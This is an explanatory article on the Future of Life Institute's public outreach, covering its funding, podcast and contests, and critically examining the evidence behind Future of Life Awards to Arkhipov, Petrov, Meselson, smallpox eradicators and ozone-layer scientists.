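# The Future of Life Institute's public outreach: its award, its podcast and its creative contests

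## What the Future of Life Institute is and why it addresses the public

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that works to reduce the risk of large-scale disaster from powerful technologies. According to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, five people founded it in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI's *Our history* dates the launch event, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to May of that year. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers who did the early work. The five founders make up the board today, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive. FLI has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe.

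FLI is mainly concerned with artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. FLI's *About us* argues that each technology could bring cures for diseases and better education if managed well, but could push humanity to the brink of extinction if managed badly. The organisation now focuses mostly on AI, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the mission as steering technology, "in particular advanced AI", towards "pro-human outcomes".

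FLI's money comes mainly from an endowment, which the programmer Vitalik Buterin created with a large, unconditional gift in 2021. FLI takes no donations from AI companies, and it states that donors have no say in its decisions, apart from Tallinn, who sits on the board. Because it has its own endowment, FLI can probably pay for films and prizes without first persuading an outside funder that they work. It does employ an "impact evaluator", whom *Our people* lists on the operations and grants team.

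The Future of Life Institute (FLI) divides its activities into Policy & Research, Grantmaking, Communications and Futures. Policy is by far the largest team, with 20 people, compared with six in Communications and four in Futures. The Futures programme began in January 2024 and tries to work out what good outcomes from new technology would look like. Outreach, meaning work for the general public or another broad audience, falls mostly to Communications. FLI's *Communications* describes a team that makes educational material, runs social media accounts, works with journalists, hosts a podcast and presents an annual award. Some projects span teams, such as the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting of more than 650 people in Washington in 2026, which FLI lists under both Communications and Futures.

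### Existential risk, AGI and superintelligence

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half covers a world in which people survive but can never again decide anything important. FLI's *Our Position on AI* (2024) covers both with the phrase "terminal disempowerment or literal extinction". FLI has sometimes used the term more loosely. *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022) defined it as a risk that could eliminate "all, or at least a significant fraction, of humanity", which would include a terrible pandemic even if humanity later recovered.

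Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Usage varies a little. A SpaceDaily news report defined it as AI that matches all human intellectual capabilities, while FLI often just writes "human-level AI".

The next stage up is superintelligence, which FLI's *Superintelligence Imagined*, the brief for a 2024 contest, defines as AI that outperforms even the most expert humans across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. It could be one very powerful system or many weaker ones working together. FLI's core worry, according to the brief, is that if people build agents more capable than themselves in every way, they should expect to lose control by default. The phrase "by default" reflects an assumption that nobody will have found a reliable way to make such a system do what people want.

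For this reason, FLI supports a pause on the most advanced AI experiments and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence. Because FLI is seeking specific policies, readers should judge its educational material on AI as advocacy as well as instruction.

### The award, the podcast and the contests

The podcast is FLI's oldest continuing outreach project. It released *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, an episode with Aguirre, as recently as 2 December 2026. The award followed in 2017. FLI co-hosted a small short-fiction contest in 2020 and then ran three larger contests of its own. The figures below are FLI's, from its *Future of Life Award*, *Worldbuilding competition* and *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) and the sources above.

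| Project | Dates | Prize money | Entries or output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast | 2015 to present | None | 140+ episodes (an undated count) |
| Future of Life Award | First given 2017 | $50,000 per winner | 24 winners, 2017–2024 |
| Worldbuilding contest | 2022 | Up to $100,000 | 144 teams, 352 people |
| Superintelligence Imagined | 2024 | $70,000 | 180+ entries |
| Keep the Future Human | 2025 | Over $100,000 | 300+ entries |

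These are modest sums. The three contests offered less than $300,000 in total, while the advertising campaign that FLI launched in February 2026 could cost up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*).

The aim of FLI's outreach has changed. In 2022 it asked contest entrants to imagine hopeful futures with AGI, and in 2024 to explain how superintelligence might threaten humanity. By 2026 it was trying to build a public movement for regulation around a declaration. FLI's communications head, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the declaration's supporters came from both the populist right and the left.

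### Understanding, hope and gratitude

FLI gives several reasons for spending money on public outreach. In its 2024 contest brief, FLI wrote that surveys already suggested people were uneasy about AI, but public debate rarely reached the question of what superintelligence would mean. In remarks that FAD Magazine printed when the contest opened, Aguirre argued that the companies racing to build the technology were putting the public at risk, so the public needed to know what it could mean, and that art was a powerful way to teach them. In its position statement, FLI also describes media about superintelligence as a way to drive "public awareness, and proportionate policy responses".

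Another reason is that warnings alone may backfire. FLI's *Our mission* presents positive visions of the future as "an antidote to prevailing defeatism", and FLI's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* argues that a vivid picture of catastrophe makes catastrophe easy to imagine. People then react to the possibility, lose sight of the probability, and may turn against the technology altogether. Reassuring them that there are many ways to reduce the danger does not solve this, FLI argued, because it gives them no reason to accept any risk. A concrete idea of the benefits might give them one. But too few people had tried to describe a good world with AGI, so FLI hoped, among other things, that the contest would supply material for its own messaging.

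This reasoning is in tension with FLI's current campaign for a moratorium on superintelligence, because in 2022 FLI treated public opposition to a technology as an unwanted side effect of frightening people. The two positions are compatible in principle, since FLI wants to stop superintelligence but encourage AI that solves particular problems, such as finding treatments for diseases. However, FLI's own account of how people respond to vivid warnings gives some reason to doubt that an audience will remember that distinction after watching a film about extinction.

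The award thanks people who did something of great value and got little recognition at the time. Chita-Tegmark calls giving thanks an essential part of working towards a good future. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Futures programme, argues that people feel powerless to fix what is wrong with the world, partly because nobody tells them about individuals who quietly did so. On this view the award is also meant to motivate people, and it works if someone who hears about a past winner becomes more ready to act.

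The award's criterion is broader than existential risk. A winner must have "helped make today dramatically better than it might otherwise have been". Applying this criterion requires judging what would have happened without the person's act, which is hard even with good historical records.

### Four steps from an audience to a law

A theory of change is the chain of steps that should lead from an activity to its intended result. FLI's statements about its AI outreach, taken together, imply a chain like this:

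1. The work reaches people.
2. Those people come to believe something new.
3. They act or vote on it.
4. Policy changes.

FLI's *Keep The Future Human*, the brief for the 2025 contest, describes the first three steps almost explicitly. It asks for work that will bring ideas to a wider range of people, get them to think more deeply, spark public discussion and motivate real-world action. The fourth step is the "policy responses" in the position statement.

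Some people drop out at each step of the chain, so a large audience at the start can lead to almost any result at the end. Suppose, for illustration, that a film reaches 10 million people, changes the minds of one in fifty, and moves one in twenty of those to write to a lawmaker. That makes 10,000 letters, which could matter a great deal if they all went to one state legislature but very little if they were spread across the world.

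Some of FLI's aims lie outside the chain, so it would be unfair to judge them by it. FLI also used the 2022 contest to look for policy ideas and new collaborators, neither of which requires a mass audience. Insofar as the award is meant to thank someone, it succeeds once the winner or the winner's family receives it.

Evidence of reach is the easiest to collect. View counts are a start, but one person can account for several views, and a count does not show how long people watched or whether they already agreed. The counts can also be unreliable. FLI's best-known film is *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short drama about autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision. *Our history* credits it with over 100 million views and its 2021 sequel with an audience of more than 10 million, yet *Communications* gives a combined figure of "75+ million" for the two. Watch time and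 some description of the audience would be more useful than either total.

FLI's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* asserts that storytelling has a significant impact on what people believe about the future. This is a claim about narrative persuasion, the change in beliefs, attitudes or intentions that a story causes without explicit argument, and researchers can test it. The cleanest design is to assign people at random to see the work or not, question both groups afterwards, and question them again some weeks later to see whether any difference lasts. An ordinary opinion poll cannot isolate a story's effect, because views on AI shift for many reasons at once, including new products, layoffs and news coverage.

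FLI's new allies do not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted. People may come to favour regulation because they worry about jobs or children's chatbots, without worrying about extinction. This may not matter much to a campaign that wants votes, but it might matter to one that wants to halt superintelligence, since laws on chatbots for children could satisfy those voters completely.

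What people tell a pollster they would do is a poor guide to what they will do, so evidence about action has to come from what they did. FLI's *Protect what's human* asks visitors to sign up for alerts and to tell their family and friends, and FLI could count at least the sign-ups. Votes are harder to interpret because an election involves many issues. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, FLI's head of US policy said that the "pro-human movement" was winning and that voters had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. Kleinman (2026), in *Statement*, attributed this to the conduct of the AI companies, which had pushed companions for children, replacements for workers and unwanted data centers. If that explanation is right, many of those voters might have reached the same view without encountering FLI's work.

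The last step, from public pressure to policy, requires the most investigation. Useful evidence would include a lawmaker citing the film or campaign, a bill using its language, or a change of position soon after a burst of public contact. Showing an effect would also require some argument that the law would not have passed anyway and that it is relevant to the danger in question.

Outreach can sometimes reach officials directly. The film *Slaughterbots* was screened for diplomats at a meeting of the United Nations convention on conventional weapons in Geneva in the month of its release. Four years later, in December 2021, the convention's conference closed without a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still reporting calls from ministers and UN officials for treaty negotiations to begin. The film may have helped keep the subject on the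 agenda in those years, but whether it did cannot be determined from its audience figures.

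## The first two awards: Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov

The first two Future of Life Awards went to Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers whom FLI credits with preventing nuclear war in 1962 and 1983. Both men made good decisions under great pressure but, as with *Slaughterbots*, nobody knows what would have happened without them. Whether either man prevented a war depends on what other people would have done next, and the evidence on that is thinner than FLI's press releases suggest.

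### Rules, money and selection

On its nomination form, the Future of Life Institute asks how the candidate directly or indirectly helped save "thousands or millions of lives" or otherwise made the present dramatically better. The award is for people who got little recognition "at the time". Petrov had already received the World Citizen Award, a German media prize and the €25,000 Dresden Peace Prize, and a film had told his story. He still qualified because this recognition came more than 20 years after the event.

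The award's criterion was narrower at first. *55 Years After Preventing Nuclear Attack, Arkhipov Honored* (Davey, 2017), the press release for the first award, described a prize for people who take "exceptional measures to safeguard the collective future of humanity", whether or not anyone had thanked them. FLI used the same words in 2018. The current wording fits later winners who fought smallpox or protected the ozone layer.

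Jaan Tallinn pays the $50,000 that the Future of Life Institute gives each winner. Anyone can nominate as many candidates as they like, each in up to 2,000 words and with supporting evidence. A successful nominator receives $3,000. FLI also invites researchers to apply for grants to investigate a possible candidate. FLI pays people to search because the world knows of Arkhipov and Petrov only through a few journalists who dug up their stories, so there are probably others whom nobody has found.

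FLI reveals little about how it chooses winners. Its nomination form mentions no jury, shortlist or scoring, and uses the phrase "If we decide to give the award to your nominee". The Future of Life Institute's *Laying the foundations for ethics and safety in computing and AI* (2024) describes FLI as seeking a particular kind of candidate that year, so staff may pick a theme before they pick a person. Davey called Arkhipov "an obvious choice" for the first award. An informal process is normal for a private prize, but there is no sign that FLI asks an outside historian to check a candidate's story before announcing the award, which would have been useful for these two winners.

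### The submarine B-59

The Cuban Missile Crisis began in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missile bases in Cuba. Four Soviet diesel submarines were already on their way to the island. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. Valentin Savitsky commanded the submarine B-59, and Arkhipov was on board as chief of staff of the four submarines' brigade.

The US Navy did not know about the nuclear torpedoes. According to the National Security Archive (2012), which publishes declassified documents, the Navy set out a procedure on 24 October for making submarines identify themselves. Its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges, and any submarine that heard them should surface. The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders said decades later that they never received it.

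On 27 October a group of US destroyers led by the aircraft carrier *Randolph* cornered B-59. Vadim Orlov, who headed the submarine's radio intercept unit, recalled in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* that the charges exploded right next to the hull. By his account, the batteries were almost flat and only the emergency lighting worked. The temperature was 45 to 50°C in most compartments and 60°C near the engines, carbon dioxide had built up to a dangerous level, and men on duty were fainting one after another. This went on for about four hours, and Savitsky could not reach the General Staff in Moscow.

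Then a louder explosion went off. Savitsky, exhausted and furious, summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to ready it. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted. But he regained control of himself, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

Savitsky probably could physically have fired the torpedo without permission from Moscow. According to Pavel Podvig, an independent researcher on Russian nuclear forces, special units kept most Soviet warheads in storage during this period, but a ship's crew had custody of its nuclear torpedoes once it had sailed. Podvig (2025) notes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Soviet weapons did not yet have electronic locks. The National Security Archive adds that the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American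 attack holed the hull.

Accounts differ on the best-known part of the story, which is who on board had to agree to a launch. In FLI's version, three officers had to authorise it, and Arkhipov, "with the power of veto", said no. According to The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, Maslennikov had agreed to fire, and Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be on this boat. In Orlov's telling, the angry captain calmed down and asked two colleagues what they thought. His account mentions no vote or veto.

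### The five missiles of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension, when the United States was openly preparing to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe. Earlier that month, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean passenger plane, killing almost 300 people.

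Soviet satellites monitored the United States for missile launches, and a computer checked their data for signs of an attack. That night it reported one launch and then four more. Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it to his superiors, and he had only minutes to do so. He could not fire any weapons himself.

Petrov's main reason for doubting the alert, according to Physics Today, was that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, and five missiles could not do that. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and thought the alert had passed through its many layers of checks suspiciously fast. Ground-based radar showed nothing unusual, but it could only have picked up the missiles some minutes later, so it probably reassured him more than it guided his decision.

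Petrov called the command centre above his and reported a false alarm before he knew it was one. In an interview 30 years later, he said he had never been sure. Investigators found that the satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off cloud tops as missile launches. His superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to describe the incident in the duty log. Petrov thought they could not reward him without punishing the people who had built the faulty system.

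### London and New York

Both men died before they could receive the award, Arkhipov in 1998 and Petrov in May 2017. Petrov's death became public only that September, when the Future of Life Institute (2017) published a tribute.

FLI held the first ceremony in London on 27 October 2017, exactly 55 years after the confrontation. According to Warships International Fleet Review, it had tracked down Arkhipov's relatives in Russia, and his daughter Elena and grandson Sergei flew in to accept the prize. Elena said her father "always thought that he did what he had to do" and never considered it heroism. Tegmark called Arkhipov "arguably the most important person in modern history". Tallinn said this century would probably bring technologies even more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so the world would badly need more people like Arkhipov. Two days later the family appeared on stage in Cambridge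 with Tegmark, Tallinn and Tallinn's two co-founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a university research group.

The second ceremony took place on 26 September 2018 at the Museum of Mathematics in New York, a few blocks from the UN General Assembly, which was in session. Petrov's daughter, also called Elena, collected the award. She and her brother Dmitry did not learn what their father had done until 1998, when a German journalist contacted the family. Dmitry was not at the ceremony. FLI's headline read "US denies visa", but Tegmark wrote in the text below it that the US embassy had delayed the visa, which made Dmitry miss his flight (*$50,000 Award to Stanislav Petrov for helping avert WWIII*, 2018). In his speech, Tegmark cited the episode as an example of how frosty relations between the US and Russia had become.

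Beatrice Fihn, who led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, used both award events to call on states to join the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The awards attracted a fair amount of press. FLI lists The Times, The Guardian, The Independent and The Atlantic for Arkhipov, and Vox, the Daily Mail and the Daily Star for Petrov, but gives no audience figures. Some of the coverage repeated FLI's account without testing it. Farand (2017) wrote in The Independent, in *Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov who prevented nuclear war 50 years ago honoured*, that a launch needed the permission of three officers and that Arkhipov refused, without mentioning that others had told the story differently. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Arkhipov Family awarded Future of Life Award* (2017) reused FLI's opening paragraph almost word for word, including "single-handedly". The Bulletin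 of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine with expertise in nuclear history, covered Petrov's award by printing *A posthumous honor for the man who saved the world* (Tegmark, 2018), a version of FLI's own announcement.

### What Arkhipov did on B-59

The Soviet commanders kept the incident secret for decades. The public first heard of it in 1995, when the journalist Alexander Mozgovoy, who had interviewed Orlov, wrote about it in a Moscow newspaper. Arkhipov responded angrily two years later at a conference in Moscow, in his only known public statement on the subject. He called the article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces (Arkhipov, 1997, *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

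The scene Arkhipov described took place after B-59 surfaced at night. An aircraft carrier and nine destroyers surrounded it. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, the raised structure from which officers command a surfaced submarine. They fired more than 300 cannon shells and switched on searchlights that blinded the men on the bridge. For a moment Savitsky did not understand what was happening and could not give orders. Once he could see again, it became clear that the planes were firing past the boat.

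Arkhipov then asked his audience to imagine that the captain had instinctively ordered an emergency dive. Once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or around it. "That is war," he said. He did not say that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo or mention any part he himself had played.

The National Security Archive (2022) treats the talk as an implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used the torpedo, and fills the gap with later testimony. The most detailed account comes from a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. Ketov said that Savitsky panicked on the tower, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked his way down the narrow stairway. According to Ketov, Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans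 were signalling and not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

| Account | Where the narrator was | Savitsky's order | Arkhipov's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On B-59, but not on the tower | Underwater, given directly to the torpedo officer | Savitsky consulted him and Maslennikov |
| Arkhipov | On the tower | None described | Not mentioned |
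| Ketov, 2012 | On another submarine | On the surface, never passed on | Recognised the signals and calmed Savitsky |
| Davey, for FLI | Not present | Underwater | Refused consent, then talked Savitsky round |

Orlov and Ketov cannot both be right about when Savitsky gave the order, unless he gave it twice. Neither of them witnessed the exchange on the tower. Two other crew members later confirmed that Savitsky had called for the torpedo, but they were not on the tower either. Savitsky had died before the 1997 conference. The draft report that the commanders prepared for Moscow in December 1962 does not mention the incident.

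Arkhipov's silence is weak evidence in either direction. He was a loyal officer who resented the publicity, so he had a motive to leave out a colleague's worst moment even if Orlov's story was entirely true. It seems likely that Savitsky called for the torpedo and that Arkhipov helped talk him out of using it. The evidence for a formal veto is much weaker, since neither Orlov nor Ketov, as the Archive reports him, describes one. The claim that Arkhipov acted "single-handedly" is hard to defend on any of the accounts.

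Svetlana Savranskaya, the historian who interviewed Ketov and translated many of the Soviet documents, places less weight on Arkhipov's role. In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines in the cuban missile crisis* (2005), she concluded that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led the commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons on more than one occasion. If so, the danger came from conditions on all four boats, and Arkhipov could reduce it on only one of them.

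Even a launch would not automatically have ended the world. The crew would have had to prepare the torpedo, fire it and hit a ship, and President Kennedy would then have had to choose a response. In his talk Arkhipov quoted Robert Kennedy's memoir, in which the president asks whether there is any way to avoid a first exchange with a Russian submarine, "almost anything but that". Kennedy clearly feared that such a clash would escalate, even without knowing that the submarines had nuclear weapons, but nobody can say with confidence what he would have done. In 2002 Thomas Blanton, then director of the National Security Archive, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, he introduced the line as "the sound bite".

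### What Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide

The case against the popular version is stronger for Petrov. That version assumes the Soviet Union had a policy of launch on warning, meaning it would fire its missiles as soon as its sensors detected an attack. Podvig argues in a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) that the United States had such a policy but the Soviet Union did not. Soviet planners expected to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. By the early 1980s they were working on an option to launch while an attack was still under way, but even then they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

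By Podvig's account, a false alarm would have had to get through these steps before it led to a launch:

1. The command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces assess the alarm.
2. The General Staff validates it and sets up a conference call with the political and military leadership, probably including the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
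3. The leaders agree to send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the Soviet system was physically unable to transmit a launch order, and this command would connect it.
4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions in the Soviet Union.
5. The leaders decide whether to retaliate. They could choose not to.

No missiles had been launched in September 1983, so there would have been no explosions, and the process should have stopped at the fourth step at the latest. Podvig thinks somebody would certainly have recognised the alarm as false along the way. He also points out that the computer sent alarms up the chain of command automatically. If that happened here, Petrov could not have kept the warning from his superiors by ignoring it. He could still tell them it was wrong, and he did.

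The Russian government takes a similar position. In 2006, when Petrov was in New York to be honoured at the United Nations, Russia's mission there stated that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war. The mission argued that a decision to use nuclear weapons required confirmation from several systems, such as ground radar, satellites and intelligence reports. Russia has an obvious interest in making its arsenal look safe, so this statement would be weak evidence on its own, but Podvig has no such interest and praises Petrov warmly.

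Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, disagreed. He described the Soviet system of 1983 as nervous, prone to mistakes and "geared to expect an attack". He thought that leaders who heard missiles were on the way and had a couple of minutes to decide would have chosen to retaliate. The disagreement is largely about whether frightened people would have followed the procedure. Podvig knows the procedure in detail, and his account of it is persuasive. But he accepts that launch on warning was technically possible, although extremely risky, and that the leaders would not have needed overwhelming evidence to send the preliminary command. He writes that "we simply don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

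### Removing one safeguard

FLI has a good reply to all this, though not one it gives in its press releases. A person can do something enormously valuable without being the last barrier against a catastrophe. If several safeguards stand between an error and a war, removing one makes it more likely that the error will lead to war.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full nuclear war would have killed 500 million people. If there was a one in five chance that B-59 would have fired its torpedo without Arkhipov, and a one in four chance that this would have led to full-scale war, his presence reduced the chance of war by five percentage points and saved 25 million lives in expectation. If Petrov's decision reduced the chance of war by one in 10,000, it still saved 50,000 lives in expectation. Either figure would meet the award's own test of thousands or millions of lives saved.

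A safeguard deserves more credit if the others would have failed with it. Officers further up the chain who looked only at the same satellite data could easily have repeated the computer's mistake. Ground radar and the requirement to wait for real explosions were not subject to that error. So Petrov's contribution was probably small if the Soviet leaders would have followed their own rules, but it could have been very large if Blair was right about them. B-59, by contrast, had no lock on its weapon and could not reach a higher headquarters, so Arkhipov probably has the better claim to credit, even though the evidence about what he did is weaker.

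FLI has written both that Arkhipov and Petrov each "may have" prevented a nuclear war and that they "single-handedly prevented nuclear war by trusting their gut instincts". Only the more cautious wording is justified. As far as Podvig knows, Petrov never claimed to have averted a war.

### Human judgement and what a hero story leaves out

At the New York ceremony, the mathematician Hannah Fry said that as algorithms take over more decisions from people, it is sometimes crucial to keep a human in the loop, as Petrov was. This is a reasonable reading of 1983. The designers of the Soviet satellite system were proud that a computer assessed the data instead of a person, but the computer got it wrong. Unlike the computer, Petrov could consider whether five missiles made any sense as an attack.

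But "gut instinct" understates Petrov's judgment, since he had specific reasons to doubt the warning. Trusting instinct is also risky advice, because an officer who follows it could make the terrible mistake of dismissing a genuine alarm. Petrov believed that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack in his place. If he was right, having a human in the loop was not enough, because the outcome depended on who was on duty that night.

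The submarine incident does not fit Fry's lesson, because the danger on B-59 came from a person and not from a machine's false warning. An officer was exhausted, cut off from Moscow and short of breathable air, and another officer of similar standing helped by reading the situation differently. If the incident supports any design rule, it is that one person should not be able to fire a nuclear weapon alone. An electronic lock would also have helped, without depending on anyone's temperament.

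Telling each story around one hero leaves out most of the people in it. Savitsky appears as the man who nearly ended the world, but in Orlov's account he also mastered his anger and chose to surface. If Ketov is right, a signalling officer who happened to be standing in a stairway delayed the order at the crucial moment. Who becomes famous also depends on luck. Tegmark wrote that American and Russian weapons have nearly been unleashed by mistake dozens of times, so presumably many other people made sensible decisions and got no publicity. A reader of his Bulletin article, Maury Markowitz, asked why Petrov gets all the attention, and named Air Marshal Slemon, a Canadian officer who dealt with a false alarm from American radar in the early 1960s.

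This also has a practical drawback. FLI hopes the award will show people how much one individual can do, but the reforms that make nuclear accidents less likely are mostly institutional: locks, independent sensors, time to decide and reliable communications. Fihn made this point in New York when she told the audience that the world could not go on "relying on luck and heroes". The problem continues today. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that missiles are on the way, before any land. Podvig suspects the wording is partly meant to keep adversaries guessing, but if Russia means it, a false alarm today could lead to a launch in fewer steps than the one Petrov reported.

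## Awards for eradicating smallpox, banning weapons, protecting the ozone layer and founding computer ethics

Arkhipov and Petrov each won the Future of Life Award for what they did in one dangerous moment. Most later winners spent years working with many other people on treaties, vaccines or research. Their results are easier to verify, since smallpox, for example, has certainly been eradicated, but it is harder to say how much credit any one person deserves.

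### Matthew Meselson and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, received the third award in April 2019 for his part in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. *Dr. Matthew Meselson Wins 2019 Future of Life Award* (Gronlund, 2019) traces his interest to a tour of Fort Detrick in the 1960s, when he worked for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The United States was making anthrax there, and Meselson learned that biological weapons were attractive because they cost less than nuclear ones. He found this illogical. A country with nuclear weapons presumably loses by making mass destruction affordable to everyone else.

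Meselson changed US policy on biological weapons with two papers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of these weapons, but the United States had never ratified it. Meselson wrote a paper arguing that it should, and Henry Kissinger, whom he knew, passed it to President Nixon. By the end of 1969 Nixon had renounced biological weapons. Some advisers then wanted to give up natural toxins but keep the right to use artificial versions of them. Meselson persuaded Nixon to reject this distinction with his second paper, and the United States destroyed its offensive stockpiles. Meselson and his colleagues then pressed for an international treaty.

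Meselson persuaded a few officials rather than a mass audience, so his success is evidence for the value of expert advice but little evidence of what films or advertising campaigns can achieve.

The case for crediting Meselson personally is fairly strong. Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, told a symposium in Meselson's honour that he was responsible for the Convention "more than any other person in the world" (Harvard Magazine, *A celebration of Matthew Meselson*, 2018). Speakers at such events tend to be generous with praise, but Carter knew the field. The Convention achieved less than its drafters hoped. Meselson's group wanted a system for verifying compliance, but the Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it.

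In 2019 FLI said the award was for "a heroic act", done "despite personal risk and without being rewarded at the time". That description fits a submarine officer much better than a professor writing policy papers, and by 2020 FLI had dropped the mention of personal risk. Tegmark was already drawing a lesson about AI, calling Meselson's red line in biology an inspiration for people who wanted a similar one against lethal autonomous weapons.

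### Viktor Zhdanov, William Foege and smallpox

Smallpox killed about 500 million people in its last century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, told the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, that a united effort could eradicate the disease within a decade. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2020* (2020), he also persuaded his own government to donate 25 million doses of vaccine to start the work in developing countries. The Assembly accepted his proposal in 1959, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it despite the Cold War.

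William Foege, an American epidemiologist, made the smallpox campaign much cheaper. Vaccinating almost everyone in a poor country takes more vaccine and staff than most programmes have. Foege instead searched for outbreaks and immunised the people most likely to catch the disease from each one, a method now called ring vaccination, which he first tested in eastern Nigeria in 1966. UW Medicine's *Passages* notes that this worked even where vaccine and medical staff were scarce. It suited smallpox because the virus infects only humans and causes an obvious rash, so health workers could find the cases and immunise the people around them. In a hypothetical region of a million people with 50 cases, vaccinating 200 people around each case would take 10,000 doses, compared with perhaps 800,000 for a mass campaign.

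FLI's video about the award credits eradication with saving 200 million lives. The source of this figure is a little unclear, since FLI attributes it to UNICEF, while Axios' *The doctors who saved millions of lives by helping eradicate smallpox* (2020) attributes it to FLI. The figure covers the whole campaign, in which thousands of people took part. Someone else might also have eventually proposed eradication without Zhdanov. But 200 million lives over 41 years is nearly five million a year, so if Zhdanov brought eradication forward by even one year, he saved millions of people, which is more than anyone can confidently claim for Arkhipov or Petrov.

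Zhdanov died in 1987, and his son and stepson received his share. FLI also translated a book about him that his wife had written under a pseudonym, with many of the names changed. The philosopher Will MacAskill has called Zhdanov "the best person who ever lived". Few people outside public health have heard of Zhdanov, so this award probably best achieved FLI's purpose of finding forgotten benefactors.

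### Three stages of saving the ozone layer

The 2021 winners worked on successive stages of protecting the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina had proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, were destroying the ozone. In 1985 Joseph Farman and his team at the British Antarctic Survey reported a hole in the layer above Antarctica, which meant the damage was happening much faster than anyone had predicted.

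Susan Solomon led an Antarctic expedition in 1986–87 that confirmed CFCs were causing the ozone loss and helped explain why it was so fast. Reactions on the surfaces of high polar clouds turn chlorine from CFCs into forms that destroy ozone in sunlight. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts CFCs, in September 1987.

After countries signed the Montreal Protocol, industry still had to replace CFCs in 240 sectors. Stephen Andersen, of the US Environmental Protection Agency, founded the treaty's technology and economics panel and co-chaired it from 1988 to 2012. He brought companies, governments and scientists together to develop substitutes. Ted Parson, a professor of environmental law, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2021* (2021) that "Andersen made the Montreal Protocol happen".

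This award partly answers the objection that hero stories neglect institutions, because Andersen's achievement was running a committee for 24 years. The choice of names is still somewhat arbitrary. South Atlantic News' *Future of Life Award for ozone hole discovery* (2021), which reprints a British Antarctic Survey notice, credits Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin with the discovery. Of the three, FLI gave the prize only to Farman, who had died.

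Gilgallon (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, writes that the Antarctic ozone hole is now closing and that the global ozone layer would have collapsed if the world had not acted. That is a good argument for the treaty. The individuals' contribution depends on how much later the world would have acted without them. Other scientists would probably have found the hole within a few years, but CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so even that delay would have done lasting damage.

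### Nuclear winter

In 2022 FLI honoured eight people for discovering and publicising nuclear winter, the severe global cooling that could follow a nuclear war. FLI held the ceremony in New York on 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, while governments were meeting there to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It hoped to draw attention back to the danger of nuclear war.

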